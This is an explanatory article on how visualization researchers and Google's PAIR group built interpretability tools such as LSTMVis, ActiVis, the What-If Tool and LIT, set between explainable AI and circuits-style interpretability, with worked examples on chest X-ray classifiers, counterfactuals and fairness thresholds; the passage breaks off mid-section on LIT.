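# Visualization research and Google's PAIR group between explainable AI and circuits-style interpretability

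## Explaining a model to its users and reverse-engineering its parts

A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers set in training, not from rules that a programmer writes. Its developers can know exactly how they trained it and still not know what it learned. Interpretability research tries to find out. One line of this research, explainable AI, explains a model's outputs to the people who use it, build it or live with its decisions. Another, circuits-style interpretability, reverse-engineers a network by studying its internal features and the connections between them.

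From about 2016, researchers with a background in data visualization built tools for looking inside machine-learning models. Some of them, at the IEEE VIS conference and in Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), worked both on explaining models to their users and on reverse-engineering the models' parts. Whether they connected the two fields depends on what each field was trying to find out, and a single image classifier is enough to show how those aims differed.

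### A chest X-ray classifier and its parts

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to detect 14 findings, including pneumonia and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The network has a standard convolutional design, DenseNet-121, which applies the same small operations at every position of an image. It outputs a score for each finding and flags the scan if the score is above a set threshold.

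Layers of neurons lie between the image and the scores. A neuron takes the outputs of earlier neurons, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds up the results and usually replaces a negative total with zero. The result for a given scan is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights in small steps so that the scores agree better with the labels on the training scans. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations differ from scan to scan.

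The last layer before the scores has 1,024 neurons, each with an activation at every square of a 10-by-10 grid laid over the scan. The network averages each neuron's 100 activations. That leaves a list of 1,024 numbers, a vector, as the layer's summary of the scan. The score for cardiomegaly is a weighted sum of that list:

score = bias + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₀₂₄a₁₀₂₄

Here the a's are the averaged activations, the w's are the weights for cardiomegaly, and the bias is a constant. As a made-up example, a neuron with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds 1 to the score, while one with an activation of 1 and a weight of −0.3 subtracts 0.3.

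Together, the 1,024 cardiomegaly weights define a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, treated as one unit of meaning. The score depends on how far the scan's vector extends along that direction. Training produced this direction because the network has a cardiomegaly output, but a layer can also contain meaningful directions that have no output. For example, another direction in the same layer might track the patient's sex or lettering in the corner of the film. A feature is the property of the input that a neuron or direction responds to.

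Attribution is an estimate of how much one part of the input or network contributed to an output. It differs from activation, since a neuron can respond strongly to a scan and still contribute nothing to the cardiomegaly score if its cardiomegaly weight is zero. In this network, one kind of attribution for a grid square is the sum of the 1,024 neurons' activations there, each multiplied by that neuron's cardiomegaly weight. Colouring every square by its total and stretching the grid to the size of the scan gives a saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of the input that an attribution method scores as important. The widely used method Grad-CAM gives the same map for this network, up to a constant factor and with negative squares set to zero.

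The average of the totals over the 100 squares equals the score minus the bias. Chapagai and colleagues point out that the map therefore rearranges the score's evidence spatially and is not an independent check on it. Other attribution methods lack this exact relation to the score. LIME, for example, blanks out regions of the image in many random combinations and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. On this classifier, LIME's maps agreed only weakly with Grad-CAM's on how concentrated the evidence was in the chest.

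The team then tested whether the maps could expose mistakes. Depending on the hospital, between 47% and 64% of the DenseNet-121 flags were wrong. If a plausible map were a sign of a correct flag, the maps for correct flags should have concentrated more on the chest than the maps for wrong ones. They did at two hospitals in Hanoi, but not at the NIH or Stanford. Even in Hanoi, the classifier's confidence separated correct flags from wrong ones better than the maps did. The paper's explanation is that a confident false alarm rests on strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a correct flag. No radiologists read the maps, so the study did not test what a trained reader might get from them.

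### Two questions about one flag

A radiologist who sees a flag on a scan will want to know why the model put it there. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) phrases the question behind research on such explanations as "Why did my model make this particular decision?" It phrases the question of mechanistic interpretability, the broader field that includes circuits-style work, as "How did my model solve this general class of problems?"

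A radiologist who asks why a model flagged a scan needs an answer they can use, such as a region of the scan, a visible object in it, or a similar scan that the model didn't flag. That answer explains one decision or a handful. Reverse-engineering the model produces an explanation in terms of neurons, directions and weights, which should hold even for scans nobody has looked at yet.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that introduced the circuits programme, defines a circuit as a subgraph of a network, made up of features and the weights that connect them. One example is a neuron that detects cars in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Its incoming weights make it respond more strongly to wheels in the lower part of its receptive field and car windows in the upper part. For the X-ray classifier, a comparable account of cardiomegaly might start from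 neurons that respond to edges, follow their weights to neurons that respond to the outline of the heart, and end with the effect of those neurons on the score.

A saliency map explains almost none of a network's computation. The cardiomegaly map uses the 1,024 weights of the final step and takes the activations below them as given. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues counted 6,963,081 adjustable parameters in their version of DenseNet-121 (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, 2018). Researchers who reverse-engineer a network try to explain the rest. Sharkey and colleagues divide this work into three steps: break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. If a test fails, researchers have to change either the hypothesis or the choice of parts.

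The terms for these two aims are less settled than the difference between them. In *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) found no agreed definition of either "interpretability" or "explainability". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) used "explainable AI" for explaining a model's decision and "interpretable AI" for understanding how the model functions, but many researchers still use the two words interchangeably.

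### A shortcut with a known cause and an unknown mechanism

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a system. They used DenseNet-121 again, with a fifteenth output for COVID-19. Like the earlier groups, they took the positive and negative scans from separate collections. The network did well on new scans from those collections but lost half its predictive performance on scans from other hospitals.

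Saliency maps suggested a reason, as they often highlighted the laterality markers, the letters or tokens that technicians place at the edge of an X-ray to tell left from right. The style of these markers differed between the two collections. The researchers tested their effect by swapping the markers of a positive and a negative scan. A marker in the style common in positive scans raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

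The experiment gives a good answer to a doctor who asks why a scan was flagged. The marker, which has nothing to do with the disease, was part of the reason. The experiment is also better evidence than a heatmap alone, because the researchers changed the input and measured the change in output. But very different internal arrangements would have produced the same result. One neuron might respond to the marker, or hundreds might each respond a little. The marker's contribution might add to the evidence from the lungs, or it might suppress that evidence. Someone who wanted to remove the shortcut without retraining the whole network would need to know which arrangement the network has.

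Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, made the same complaint about the studies by DeGrave's and Zech's groups and looked for the responsible parts. They studied a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and uses components called attention heads to determine how much information flows from each patch to the others. In the first scan they examined, one of the 144 heads put 34.6% of its attention on a single corner patch containing printed text. This head favoured the corner over the lungs in 123 of 200 scans. When they painted over the text with realistic tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by half in those 123 scans and hardly changed in the others.

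In a version of the network that other developers had adapted to chest diagnosis, switching the head off changed 4.9% of the diagnoses for the 123 affected scans and 5.2% for the rest. Switching off three suspect heads together changed 9.8% and 11.7%. If the diagnoses relied on a shortcut through this head, they should have changed more often for the affected scans. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other heads carry the same information and compensate. That may be right, but the figures fit at least two other explanations. The adapted classifier may not use the corner text for its diagnoses at all, since the painting test measured the head's attention, not the network's diagnoses. Or it may identify the hospital by other means. In Zech and colleagues' experiments, a network trained to name the hospital could do so with at least 95% certainty from most of the image's 49 squares taken one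 at a time, although the heatmaps showed a bright spot at the metal token in the corner.

DeGrave's group identified a cause in the input but not the mechanism. Muhumuza and Kalenzi identified a component of the model but didn't show that it affected the diagnosis. A full account of the shortcut would need the input cause, the component, and the path between them.

Saliency maps also cannot answer some questions about a model's decisions, even when those questions don't concern its internal mechanism. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) examined whether a pneumonia classifier's output depended on the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the patient. Pixels all over the image, including the lungs, carry that information, so a heatmap could not show whether the classifier used it. The researchers instead predicted the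 direction from the classifier's pneumonia score, and did far better than chance.

### Visualization research, IEEE VIS and PAIR

Visualization research studies what Stasko, in *Visual Analytics*, quotes a standard definition as calling computer-supported, interactive visual representations of data that "amplify cognition". VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* (2010) defines visual analytics as the combination of automated analysis with interactive visualizations to understand, reason and make decisions about very large and complex data sets. This approach suits neural networks well. For the X-ray classifier, a visual analytics tool might group thousands of scans by their activations, let a developer select a cluster of false alarms, and show which neurons respond more to those scans than to others.

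A visualization tool can help explain a model to its users or reverse-engineer its parts. In a 2018 survey of deep learning visualization, Hohman and colleagues put attribution heatmaps and images of what neurons respond to under the same heading. They counted model developers, model users and newcomers among the audiences for visualization.

IEEE VIS is the main academic conference on data visualization. It began in 1990, and until 2020 it consisted of three conferences held together, including VAST, which covered visual analytics. The three then merged into one, as IEEE VIS announced in *Things are Changing in 2021*.

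PAIR is a Google research group that the visualization researchers Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas founded in July 2017. In their announcement, *PAIR* (2017), they described its subject as the "human side" of AI and named three audiences: engineers and researchers, experts in other fields such as doctors, and everyday users. The stated goals included helping engineers understand machine-learning systems, but not reverse-engineering networks.

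### What the word "bridge" would mean

Calling these researchers a bridge between explainable AI and circuits-style interpretability involves four claims, and some can be true even if others are false. For example, people can move between fields without bringing their methods, and a workshop can attract two audiences that ignore each other's papers.

1. The same people worked on both sides. A shared employer is not enough for this. Individual researchers must have produced explanations for users and also analysed the internal parts of networks.

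2. The same venues hosted both kinds of work, so that people who came for one would meet the other. One early sign is that Chris Olah presented the ideas of *Zoom In* as a keynote at VISxAI 2019, a workshop on visualization and AI explainability, before they appeared in print.

3. Methods passed across. Attribution is an obvious candidate, because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, observe, the techniques that score pixels can also score a network's internal units. Resemblance alone proves little, though, since two groups can arrive at the same technique separately. The claim needs evidence that one side took the method from the other.

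4. Standards of evidence passed across. Researchers from human-computer interaction often judge an explanation by whether it helps people in a user study. Olah and colleagues propose a different test for circuits: anyone who understands one should be able to predict what will happen after an edit to its weights. For this claim to hold, researchers on one side must have begun to ask for the other side's kind of test, and to change their conclusions when a result failed it.

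## Visual analytics systems for inspecting neural networks

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code, then looked for neurons with a recognizable function. They showed their findings as passages of text, with each character coloured by one neuron's activation. One neuron, for example, switches on inside quotations. The picture is convincing, but it covers only one passage, so a reader cannot use it to check the same neuron on another passage or to find other neurons that behave alike.

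A visual analytics system makes such checks possible. It shows the same data in several linked views, so that selecting an item in one highlights it in the others. The user can also filter the data and move from an overview to the details of one example. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, describe the work as a loop of exploration and verification. The user acts on the display, notices a pattern, interprets it using prior knowledge, and acts again to check the interpretation. Suppose a developer finds that one neuron of the X-ray classifier is active for most false alarms, and suspects that it responds to the metal marker. The developer can then filter for other scans with the same marker. If the neuron is inactive on those scans, the guess was probably wrong.

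### Selecting and matching in LSTMVis

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, built this loop into a tool for recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time. After each word it computes a new vector of activations, hₜ, from the word's own vector xₜ and the previous activations:

hₜ = RNN(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Any information the network uses from earlier in the text has to be in that vector. The team worked mainly with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a variant that keeps information over longer distances. Each entry of the vector is one hidden unit, and the tool plots the unit's activation at each word as a line across the text. An early prototype used a heatmap with one row per unit. The team dropped it partly because neighbouring rows looked related, although the order of the units is arbitrary.

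A session has four steps.

1. The user selects a phrase that might illustrate some property, such as "a little prince".

2. The user sets a threshold ℓ. The tool keeps the units whose activation is at least ℓ at every word of the phrase. Call this set S₁. The user can also require the units to be off just before or just after the phrase, which removes units that are on most of the time.

3. The tool searches the dataset for other passages with the same pattern. For a candidate passage it collects the set S₂ of units that stay at or above ℓ throughout, and ranks the passage by the size of S₁ ∩ S₂, the number of units the two sets share. Between passages with equal overlap, it prefers the one with fewer additional active units.

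4. The tool lists the 50 best matches beside annotations such as each word's part of speech. If the matches share a label, the user has a hypothesis about what the units track. If they don't, the user changes the selection or gives up the idea.

The team first tried the tool on an artificial language of nested parentheses, where they knew the right answer. When they selected the start of a fourth level of nesting, the tool returned other fourth-level passages of varying length.

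Their main finding concerned English grammar. They trained a network with 650 hidden units to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated text that includes *Wall Street Journal* articles, but didn't train it to label phrases. When they selected the phrase "a very marked improvement", all the matches they found were noun phrases, beginning with different words. When they selected "has invited", the start of a verb phrase, they found verb phrases.

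Strobelt and colleagues wrote that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" such a hypothesis, so they checked it outside the tool. They computed S₁ for every noun phrase and verb phrase in the annotated part of the collection and plotted the results using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The two kinds of phrase separated in the plot. This is stronger evidence than the list of matches because it includes phrases that a search for the best 50 would leave out. It shows that the units carry information about phrase type, although the network might not use that information to predict the next word.

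The project also produced two negative results. Overviews of the whole dataset did little to reveal interpretable patterns, so the team dropped the usual advice to start with one and had users start from a phrase. In text and biological data, single units rarely had a readable meaning, except for units linked to quotation marks, brackets and commas. Single units were easier to interpret in a dataset of 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, where some switched on at the start of a standard progression and off when it resolved.

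To evaluate the tool, the team released it in June 2016 and tracked its use. The website had about 5,600 visitors in its first week and 19,500 page views after 300 days. By then, around 400 programmers had starred the code on GitHub, and more than 95 had copied it to make their own changes. Only about 10% of the site's users tried the online demo, and most of those stayed with the datasets from the introductory video. Some outside use was more substantial. For example, a genomics researcher noticed that one layer of a network was using very few of its units. These results are good evidence of interest, but they don't show how often users' hypotheses were right or whether static plots would have worked as well.

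### Single cases and subsets in ActiVis

Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) built *ActiVis* at Facebook, where it had to support many kinds of models and datasets with up to billions of rows. They designed it with more than 15 of the company's engineers, researchers and data scientists. Some checked a model on individual examples they knew well, while others found it more useful to look at groups of examples, such as all articles on one topic.

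ActiVis puts both in one table. The columns are the neurons of a chosen layer. A row is either a single example or a subset that the user defines, and darker cells mean stronger activation. For a subset S, the cell for neuron j holds the average

āⱼ = (1/|S|) Σ aᵢⱼ, summed over the examples i in S.

The first version of the tool could show only one example's activations at a time and coloured them differently from the subset averages, so users couldn't compare examples. Treating examples and subsets as the same kind of table row fixed this. A scatter plot beside the table uses t-SNE, a method that places examples with similar activations near each other. Pointing at a row highlights its examples in the plot. A diagram of the model's architecture lets the user choose the layer, and a panel separates correctly classified examples from misclassified ones.

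Kahng and colleagues illustrate the tool with a hypothetical user whose network sorts questions into six types. The network misclassifies many questions that ask for a number as requests for a description. The user sees that these often begin with "What is", as in "What is the diameter of a golf ball?", and creates a subset of all the questions that begin this way. The subset's averaged row has no clear pattern. She concludes that the network may not have learned to distinguish the different kinds of "What is" question, and trains new models that consider longer sequences of words.

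The averaged row is weak evidence for the diagnosis, though the new models may still be worth trying. The subset mixes questions of different types, and averaging their activations could blur the patterns together even if the network separated those types perfectly. Splitting the subset by correct label and comparing the rows, which ActiVis allows, would be a better check. When the team tried adding statistics for each neuron during the design, some Facebook researchers warned that such summaries could mislead, so the team added the scatter plot.

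Facebook deployed ActiVis on its machine-learning platform. In the published evaluation, three employees each spent an hour with the researchers, exploring their own models while thinking aloud. One decided to change the training settings after noticing that texts with very different content produced similar activations and that some neurons never activated. Kahng and colleagues don't report whether the change helped, and they leave a long-term study of the tool's effect on training to future work.

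Subramonyam and Hullman examined 52 papers on visualization for machine learning, including ActiVis. Most promised concrete improvements to a model or its training, but more often than not the researchers didn't test for those improvements directly. Many also relied on the same small group of experts to design a tool and to judge it.

### Two tools from Google's visualization team

PAIR's founders, Viégas and Wattenberg, were also among the creators of two tools for users of TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. TensorFlow turns a developer's program into a graph whose nodes are operations, such as a matrix multiplication, and whose edges carry arrays of numbers. Standard layout software drew even a beginner's model as a tangle. Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues, in *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow*, made the graph readable in stages:

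- Their TensorFlow Graph Visualizer moves minor operations, such as those that log data, out of the main diagram.
- It groups the remaining nodes by the names that developers give to parts of their code, and merges all the edges between two groups into one.
- It sets aside nodes that connect to almost everything, and marks their links with small icons.
- The user opens a group to see the operations inside.

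Developers used the diagrams to check that their code had built what they intended. Many renamed parts of their programs until the diagram matched how they thought about the model. IEEE VIS's *Best Paper Awards* (2017) lists the work as that year's best paper at VAST, the same conference where Kahng presented ActiVis.

However, the diagram is of limited use for reverse-engineering because it shows the operations that a programmer specified and looks the same before and after training. A circuit is also a graph, but its nodes are features that the network learned. Visualization researchers later drew graphs of learned features, notably in Summit, a 2019 system.

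*Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that comes closer to showing what a network learned. An embedding assigns a vector to each item in a collection, such as a word or a song. The tool projects these vectors into two or three dimensions. The user can click a point to list its nearest neighbours, or isolate a cluster and recompute the projection for it alone.

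In interviews at Google, some of the tool's prospective users wanted more than neighbours and clusters. They were interested in meaningful directions, like the one from "man" to "woman" that earlier researchers had found in word embeddings. Smilkov and colleagues noted that the individual coordinates of an embedding typically have no meaning of their own, so a user has to find such directions. Their tool builds one from two text searches. It averages the vectors that match each search and subtracts one average from the other:

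direction = mean of group A − mean of group B

It then uses this direction as an axis for the plot. In a collection of common email phrases, the team compared those ending in full stops with those ending in exclamation marks and found a surprisingly regular relationship.

This is a direction in the same sense as the cardiomegaly direction in the X-ray classifier, except that the user defines it. The tool will draw an axis for almost any two searches, even if the axis is meaningless, because two groups of points nearly always have different averages. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, even two small random groups can look well separated along the line between them. To find out whether the axis means anything, the user needs to test it on items that weren't used to define it.

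Researchers still build tools of this kind. *Embedding Atlas* (2025) presents a viewer that handles millions of points and lets users filter them by metadata, such as the country and rating of a reviewed wine. Its evaluation compares the viewer's features with those of competing tools and measures its rendering speed.

### Six questions about deep learning visualization

By 2018 there were enough of these systems for Hohman and colleagues to organize their survey around six questions.

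| Question | Categories in the survey |
|---|---|
| Why visualize? | To interpret and explain models, debug them, compare them, or teach deep learning |
| Who uses it? | Model developers, model users, non-experts |
| What do they visualize? | Architecture, learned weights, individual units, neurons as dimensions of a space, aggregated information |
| How? | Network diagrams, scatter plots, line charts, analysis of examples, interactive experiments, attribution and feature visualization |
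| When? | During training, after training |
| Where? | Application areas and research communities |

A single system can fit several categories under one question. ActiVis, for example, shows individual neurons and also averages over groups of examples.

The categories show that visualization researchers were already examining individual units while they were building tools for people with no knowledge of machine learning. Some tools did both. TensorFlow Playground, another project involving Viégas and Wattenberg, draws a small network with its neurons as nodes and its weights as links. Beginners can change the design in a web browser and watch the network train. Tzeng and Ma had already presented networks drawn with nodes and links at the IEEE Visualization conference in 2005.

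The Playground can do this because its networks are tiny. Such diagrams become unreadable as networks grow, and tools for larger models usually had a narrower audience. Strobelt and colleagues built LSTMVis for people who design or train networks and left simplified views for end users to future work.

In their 2018 survey, Hohman and colleagues credited attribution heatmaps and feature visualization to researchers in AI and computer vision, whose work was rarely interactive. They suggested that visualization researchers borrow these techniques and build them into their own systems.

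### A unit that seems to track quotation marks

Suppose an LSTMVis user selects a quoted phrase and searches for hidden units that are on during the phrase and off just before and after it. Only one unit fits, and all 50 matching passages are also quotations. How much has the user learned?

The display shows that, in these passages, the unit's activation indicates whether a word is inside a quotation. Karpathy and colleagues' quotation neuron tracked a passage of about 230 characters, although their training method carried error signals back over only 100. They hypothesized that such neurons first develop on shorter passages and then generalize to longer ones.

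It is less clear that "quotation" is the right name for what the unit tracks. Most quotations in a novel are speech, so a unit that responded to dialogue would produce much the same matches. To tell the two apart, the user could look for titles in quotation marks, or for speech without them. A list of matches also leaves out every quotation where the unit stayed off, and 50 passages are a small part of a dataset that typically has more than a million words.

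More recent displays address some of these problems. The dashboards in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) cover 20 randomly sampled neurons and show contexts that activate each one at several levels of intensity. They also use each neuron's output weights to estimate which words or word fragments it makes more or less likely.

A unit that appears to encode a property may not be the only one that does. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) compares looking at activations to find out what a network does with "searching for a needle in a haystack". It instead uses a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the network's activations. The probe can succeed whether one unit encodes the property or several do so together, so it tests for information that a display of single units could miss.

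The user has to intervene to establish that the network uses the unit to close quotations, because neither the display nor the probe can show this. For example, the user could fix the unit at its average activation and measure whether the network still predicts the closing mark. Researchers were already running such tests on LSTMs when Hohman's survey appeared. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (Hasani, Amini and colleagues, 2018) ranked cells by their contribution to the output and used ablation (disabling parts of a network) to relate the cells' behaviour to accuracy. A null result would still be ambiguous because other units might compensate, as with Muhumuza and Kalenzi's attention heads.

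In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) carried out a much fuller test on a network trained on Python code. A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The researchers forced most of the network's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections to trace. They found that the first layer computes two signals. One is positive for either kind of opening mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

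The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Gao and colleagues found that the network could still do the tasks when they fixed everything outside their circuits at its average activation, but performance fell severely when they fixed only the circuits this way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) follows up by examining the quotation circuit one weight at a time, and finds that one of its neurons fires on double quotation marks and another on single ones.

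This result establishes far more than a display can, but it came from a network built to be easy to analyze, and Gao and colleagues describe such networks as extremely inefficient to train and run. They also checked whether the parts of the circuit kept the same meaning across all of the training text, and some did not. A unit can be necessary for closing a string and still respond to something else in other contexts. To discover that, a researcher has to go back to the unit's activations on ordinary text.

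## Testing a model by changing its inputs with the What-If Tool and LIT

DeGrave's group swapped the laterality markers of two X-rays, compared a COVID-19 classifier's predictions, and found that the classifier used the markers. They didn't need to examine its neurons. Testing a model by changing its inputs and observing its outputs is called counterfactual probing. The name comes from the counterfactual, an input that resembles a given one but receives a different prediction.

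A counterfactual test shows how a model's output changes after a particular change to the input, whereas an attribution method scores each part of the input by its importance. An attribution method might rank income as the most important feature of a refused loan application, but the applicant still wouldn't know whether an extra $5,000 would have been enough. The distinction isn't sharp, because LIME and some other attribution methods also alter the input many times before condensing the results into one score per part.

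LSTMVis and ActiVis show a network's activations but not whether those activations affect the output. Counterfactual tests, like the marker swap, show how changing the input affects the output, without revealing the mechanism.

PAIR built two tools for testing a model by changing its inputs: the What-If Tool, released in 2018, and the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), released in 2020.

### Editing one person in the census data

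*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that treats any model as a black box. Users often have no access to a model's internals, and in early trials they disliked writing the extra code needed to display them. The team had hoped to reach journalists and activists as well as engineers, but the tool requires a trained model and a dataset, so the team settled for users with some machine learning experience.

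The running example uses a neural network and a simple linear model to predict from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The tool plots 500 people by the two models' scores, so the models disagree about anyone far from the diagonal. Wexler and colleagues picked a person with a capital gain of $3,411, whom the network classified as a low earner and the linear model as a high earner.

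They first raised the person's capital gain to $20,000 and ran the network again. Its score for high income rose from 0.336 to 0.991. This suggests that the network treats capital gains as a sign of high income.

They then used the tool to find the nearest counterfactual, the most similar person in the data whom the network had classified as a high earner. This person was slightly younger and worked longer hours, but had a capital gain of $0.

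A partial dependence plot resolved the puzzle. To draw one, the tool varies one feature of a person, keeps the others fixed, and plots the model's score at each value. The linear model's score rose steadily with capital gains. The network's score was low for small gains and higher for large gains or none. About 90% of the people in the data had no capital gains, which helps explain why the network had learned to more or less ignore a zero.

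By default, the tool tries ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. If capital gains run from $0 to $100,000, those values are about $11,000 apart, so the tool can miss a dip at $3,000. The user can set a narrower range to avoid this.

The tool can also average the plot over everyone in the dataset. For feature j and value v, it computes

average score at v = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ with feature j set to v), summed over the n people,

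where f is the model. An average can be flat even when the feature matters, if it raises some people's scores and lowers others'. The plots for individuals are a check on this.

### Which counterfactual is nearest

The What-If Tool finds the nearest counterfactual by measuring the distance between two people who differ in several features. It first computes a distance for each feature.

- For a numeric feature, it takes the absolute difference between the two values and divides it by the feature's standard deviation across the dataset.
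- For a categorical feature, the distance is 0 if the values match. If they differ, it is the probability that any two examples in the dataset share a value for that feature.

It then adds up these distances (the L1 norm). Users can instead choose the square root of the sum of the squared distances (the L2 norm), an option some early users asked for.

Here is an invented illustration. A loan classifier gives an applicant a score of 0.42 and refuses the loan, because the threshold is 0.5. In the lender's data, the standard deviations are $20,000 for income, 10 years for age and 4 years for time in the current job. Half the people rent, 40% own their home and 10% have some other arrangement, so the chance that two of them match is 0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.42. The classifier approved three similar people:

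| Person | Income | Age | Years in job | Housing | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | $40,000 | 30 | 2 | Rents | – | – |
| A | $46,000 | 32 | 2 | Rents | 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.36 |
| B | $40,000 | 30 | 3 | Owns | 0.25 + 0.42 = 0.67 | 0.49 |
| C | $40,000 | 26 | 2 | Rents | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The nearest counterfactual under the default L1 norm is C, who differs from the applicant only in being four years younger. Under the L2 norm, it is A, who earns $6,000 more and is two years older. Neither answer is more correct, because the model is the same and the choice of norm is a convention.

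The rule for categories makes the search favour counterfactuals that differ in features with many rare values, regardless of how the model uses those features. If a feature has hundreds of possible values and none is common, two people rarely match on it, so a mismatch adds almost nothing to the distance. If 90% of people share one value, a mismatch adds more than 0.8.

### Thresholds for two groups

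Someone has to choose the threshold for a classifier like this one. *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an earlier visualization by PAIR founders Wattenberg and Viégas and fairness researcher Hardt, explains how such thresholds can be unfair. The What-If Tool generalizes that visualization.

In the What-If Tool, the user sets how much a wrong yes counts relative to a wrong no, and the tool finds the threshold with the lowest weighted total of errors on the loaded data. If the two errors count equally, this threshold has the highest accuracy. The tool can also set a separate threshold for each group, either to minimize the weighted errors alone or to meet one of three fairness criteria. Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to get a yes. Equal opportunity requires that, among people who deserve a yes, such as applicants who would repay a loan, the same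 share of each group gets one. Equal accuracy requires the same share of correct decisions in each group.

Suppose the lender in the illustration has two groups of 100 applicants. Sixty applicants in group 1 would repay a loan, and 40 in group 2 would.

| Rule | Thresholds (group 1, group 2) | Approved (group 1, group 2) | Repayers approved, group 1 | Repayers approved, group 2 | Approved loans that default |
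|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0.5, 0.5 | 60, 30 | 51 of 60 (85%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 13 |
| Demographic parity | 0.6, 0.3 | 50, 50 | 45 of 60 (75%) | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | 22 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.6, 0.4 | 50, 40 | 45 of 60 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 |

With a single threshold, people who would repay are more likely to get a loan if they are in group 1. Under demographic parity, they are more likely to get one if they are in group 2. Equal opportunity removes the gap, but fewer people are still approved in group 2 than in group 1. Under either fairness criterion, the refused applicant, whose score was 0.42, would get the loan only if they were in group 2.

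Wexler and colleagues' one-line definition of equal opportunity loosely refers to correct predictions among the people who got a yes. The equal-opportunity row of the table would fail that test, since 90% of approved applicants in group 1 repay and 75% in group 2. The version used here is the original criterion, which *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) describes as a condition on people with the beneficial outcome. The original criterion has a practical drawback for a lender, who never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

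In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the equal opportunity criterion and used US credit scores to compare its effect on profit with that of demographic parity. In one setting, equal opportunity across racial groups kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, compared with 69.8% for demographic parity and 99.3% for a single threshold for everyone.

These figures don't determine which criterion a lender should adopt. In the tool's launch post, Wexler (2018) called such numbers a starting point and wrote that assessing fairness depends on the overall context.

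### Two bugs and a study of police stops

In one of the three case studies in the What-If Tool's published evaluation, a researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 examples and a model that was already in use. The researcher edited values by hand, then turned to partial dependence plots. The plot for one feature that should have mattered a great deal was flat for every example. The researcher checked the code and found a bug that stopped the feature from reaching the deployed model. A flat plot could also mean that a model had learned to ignore the feature.

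In another case, a software engineer compared two versions of a model that predicts a patient's future value on a health measure from an earlier value. The first version's predictions were almost always higher. The engineer plotted the training data and traced the difference to code that had swapped the first and last measurements. Standard accuracy figures did not reveal the error because the test data contained the same swap. The engineer said, "The model was just solving a different problem." The engineer found the error by comparing models and plotting data rather than by changing inputs.

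Both stories are better evidence than most evaluations of visual analytics systems provide, because the user's interpretation led to a bug that could be confirmed in the code. But the tool's makers chose which stories to tell, and they don't report how often users followed a false lead or how long ordinary debugging would have taken.

In the last case study, which is harder to interpret, a group of MIT students used more than 150,000 records of stops by the Boston police to train a linear classifier that predicts whether officers searched or frisked the person. As the students expected, age, gender and race mattered. But for many stops, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer, apart from the date and time. The students concluded that the officer was the most salient feature.

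The tool's distance rule could produce this pattern by itself. If 500 officers had made equal numbers of stops, a different officer would add only 0.002 to the distance, so the search would pick out pairs with different officers even if race or age had a larger effect on the classifier. The pairs do suggest that the officer's identity can change a prediction, although the date and time, which were also inputs, might contribute. To rank the features, the students could have changed each one in turn on the same stops and counted how many predictions flipped. That ranking would describe their classifier, and would apply to the police department only as far as the classifier reproduces the officers' decisions.

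### From a suspicion to a test in LIT

Changing a sentence is harder than changing a number in a table, because there are many ways to do it and most of them alter more than one thing. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with generators, which take an example and return altered versions of it. One replaces chosen words, such as "great" with "terrible". Another translates a sentence into a second language and back to get a paraphrase. A third, HotFlip, searches for small changes that make the model fail. Users can also edit the text by hand, and LIT records which example each new one came from.

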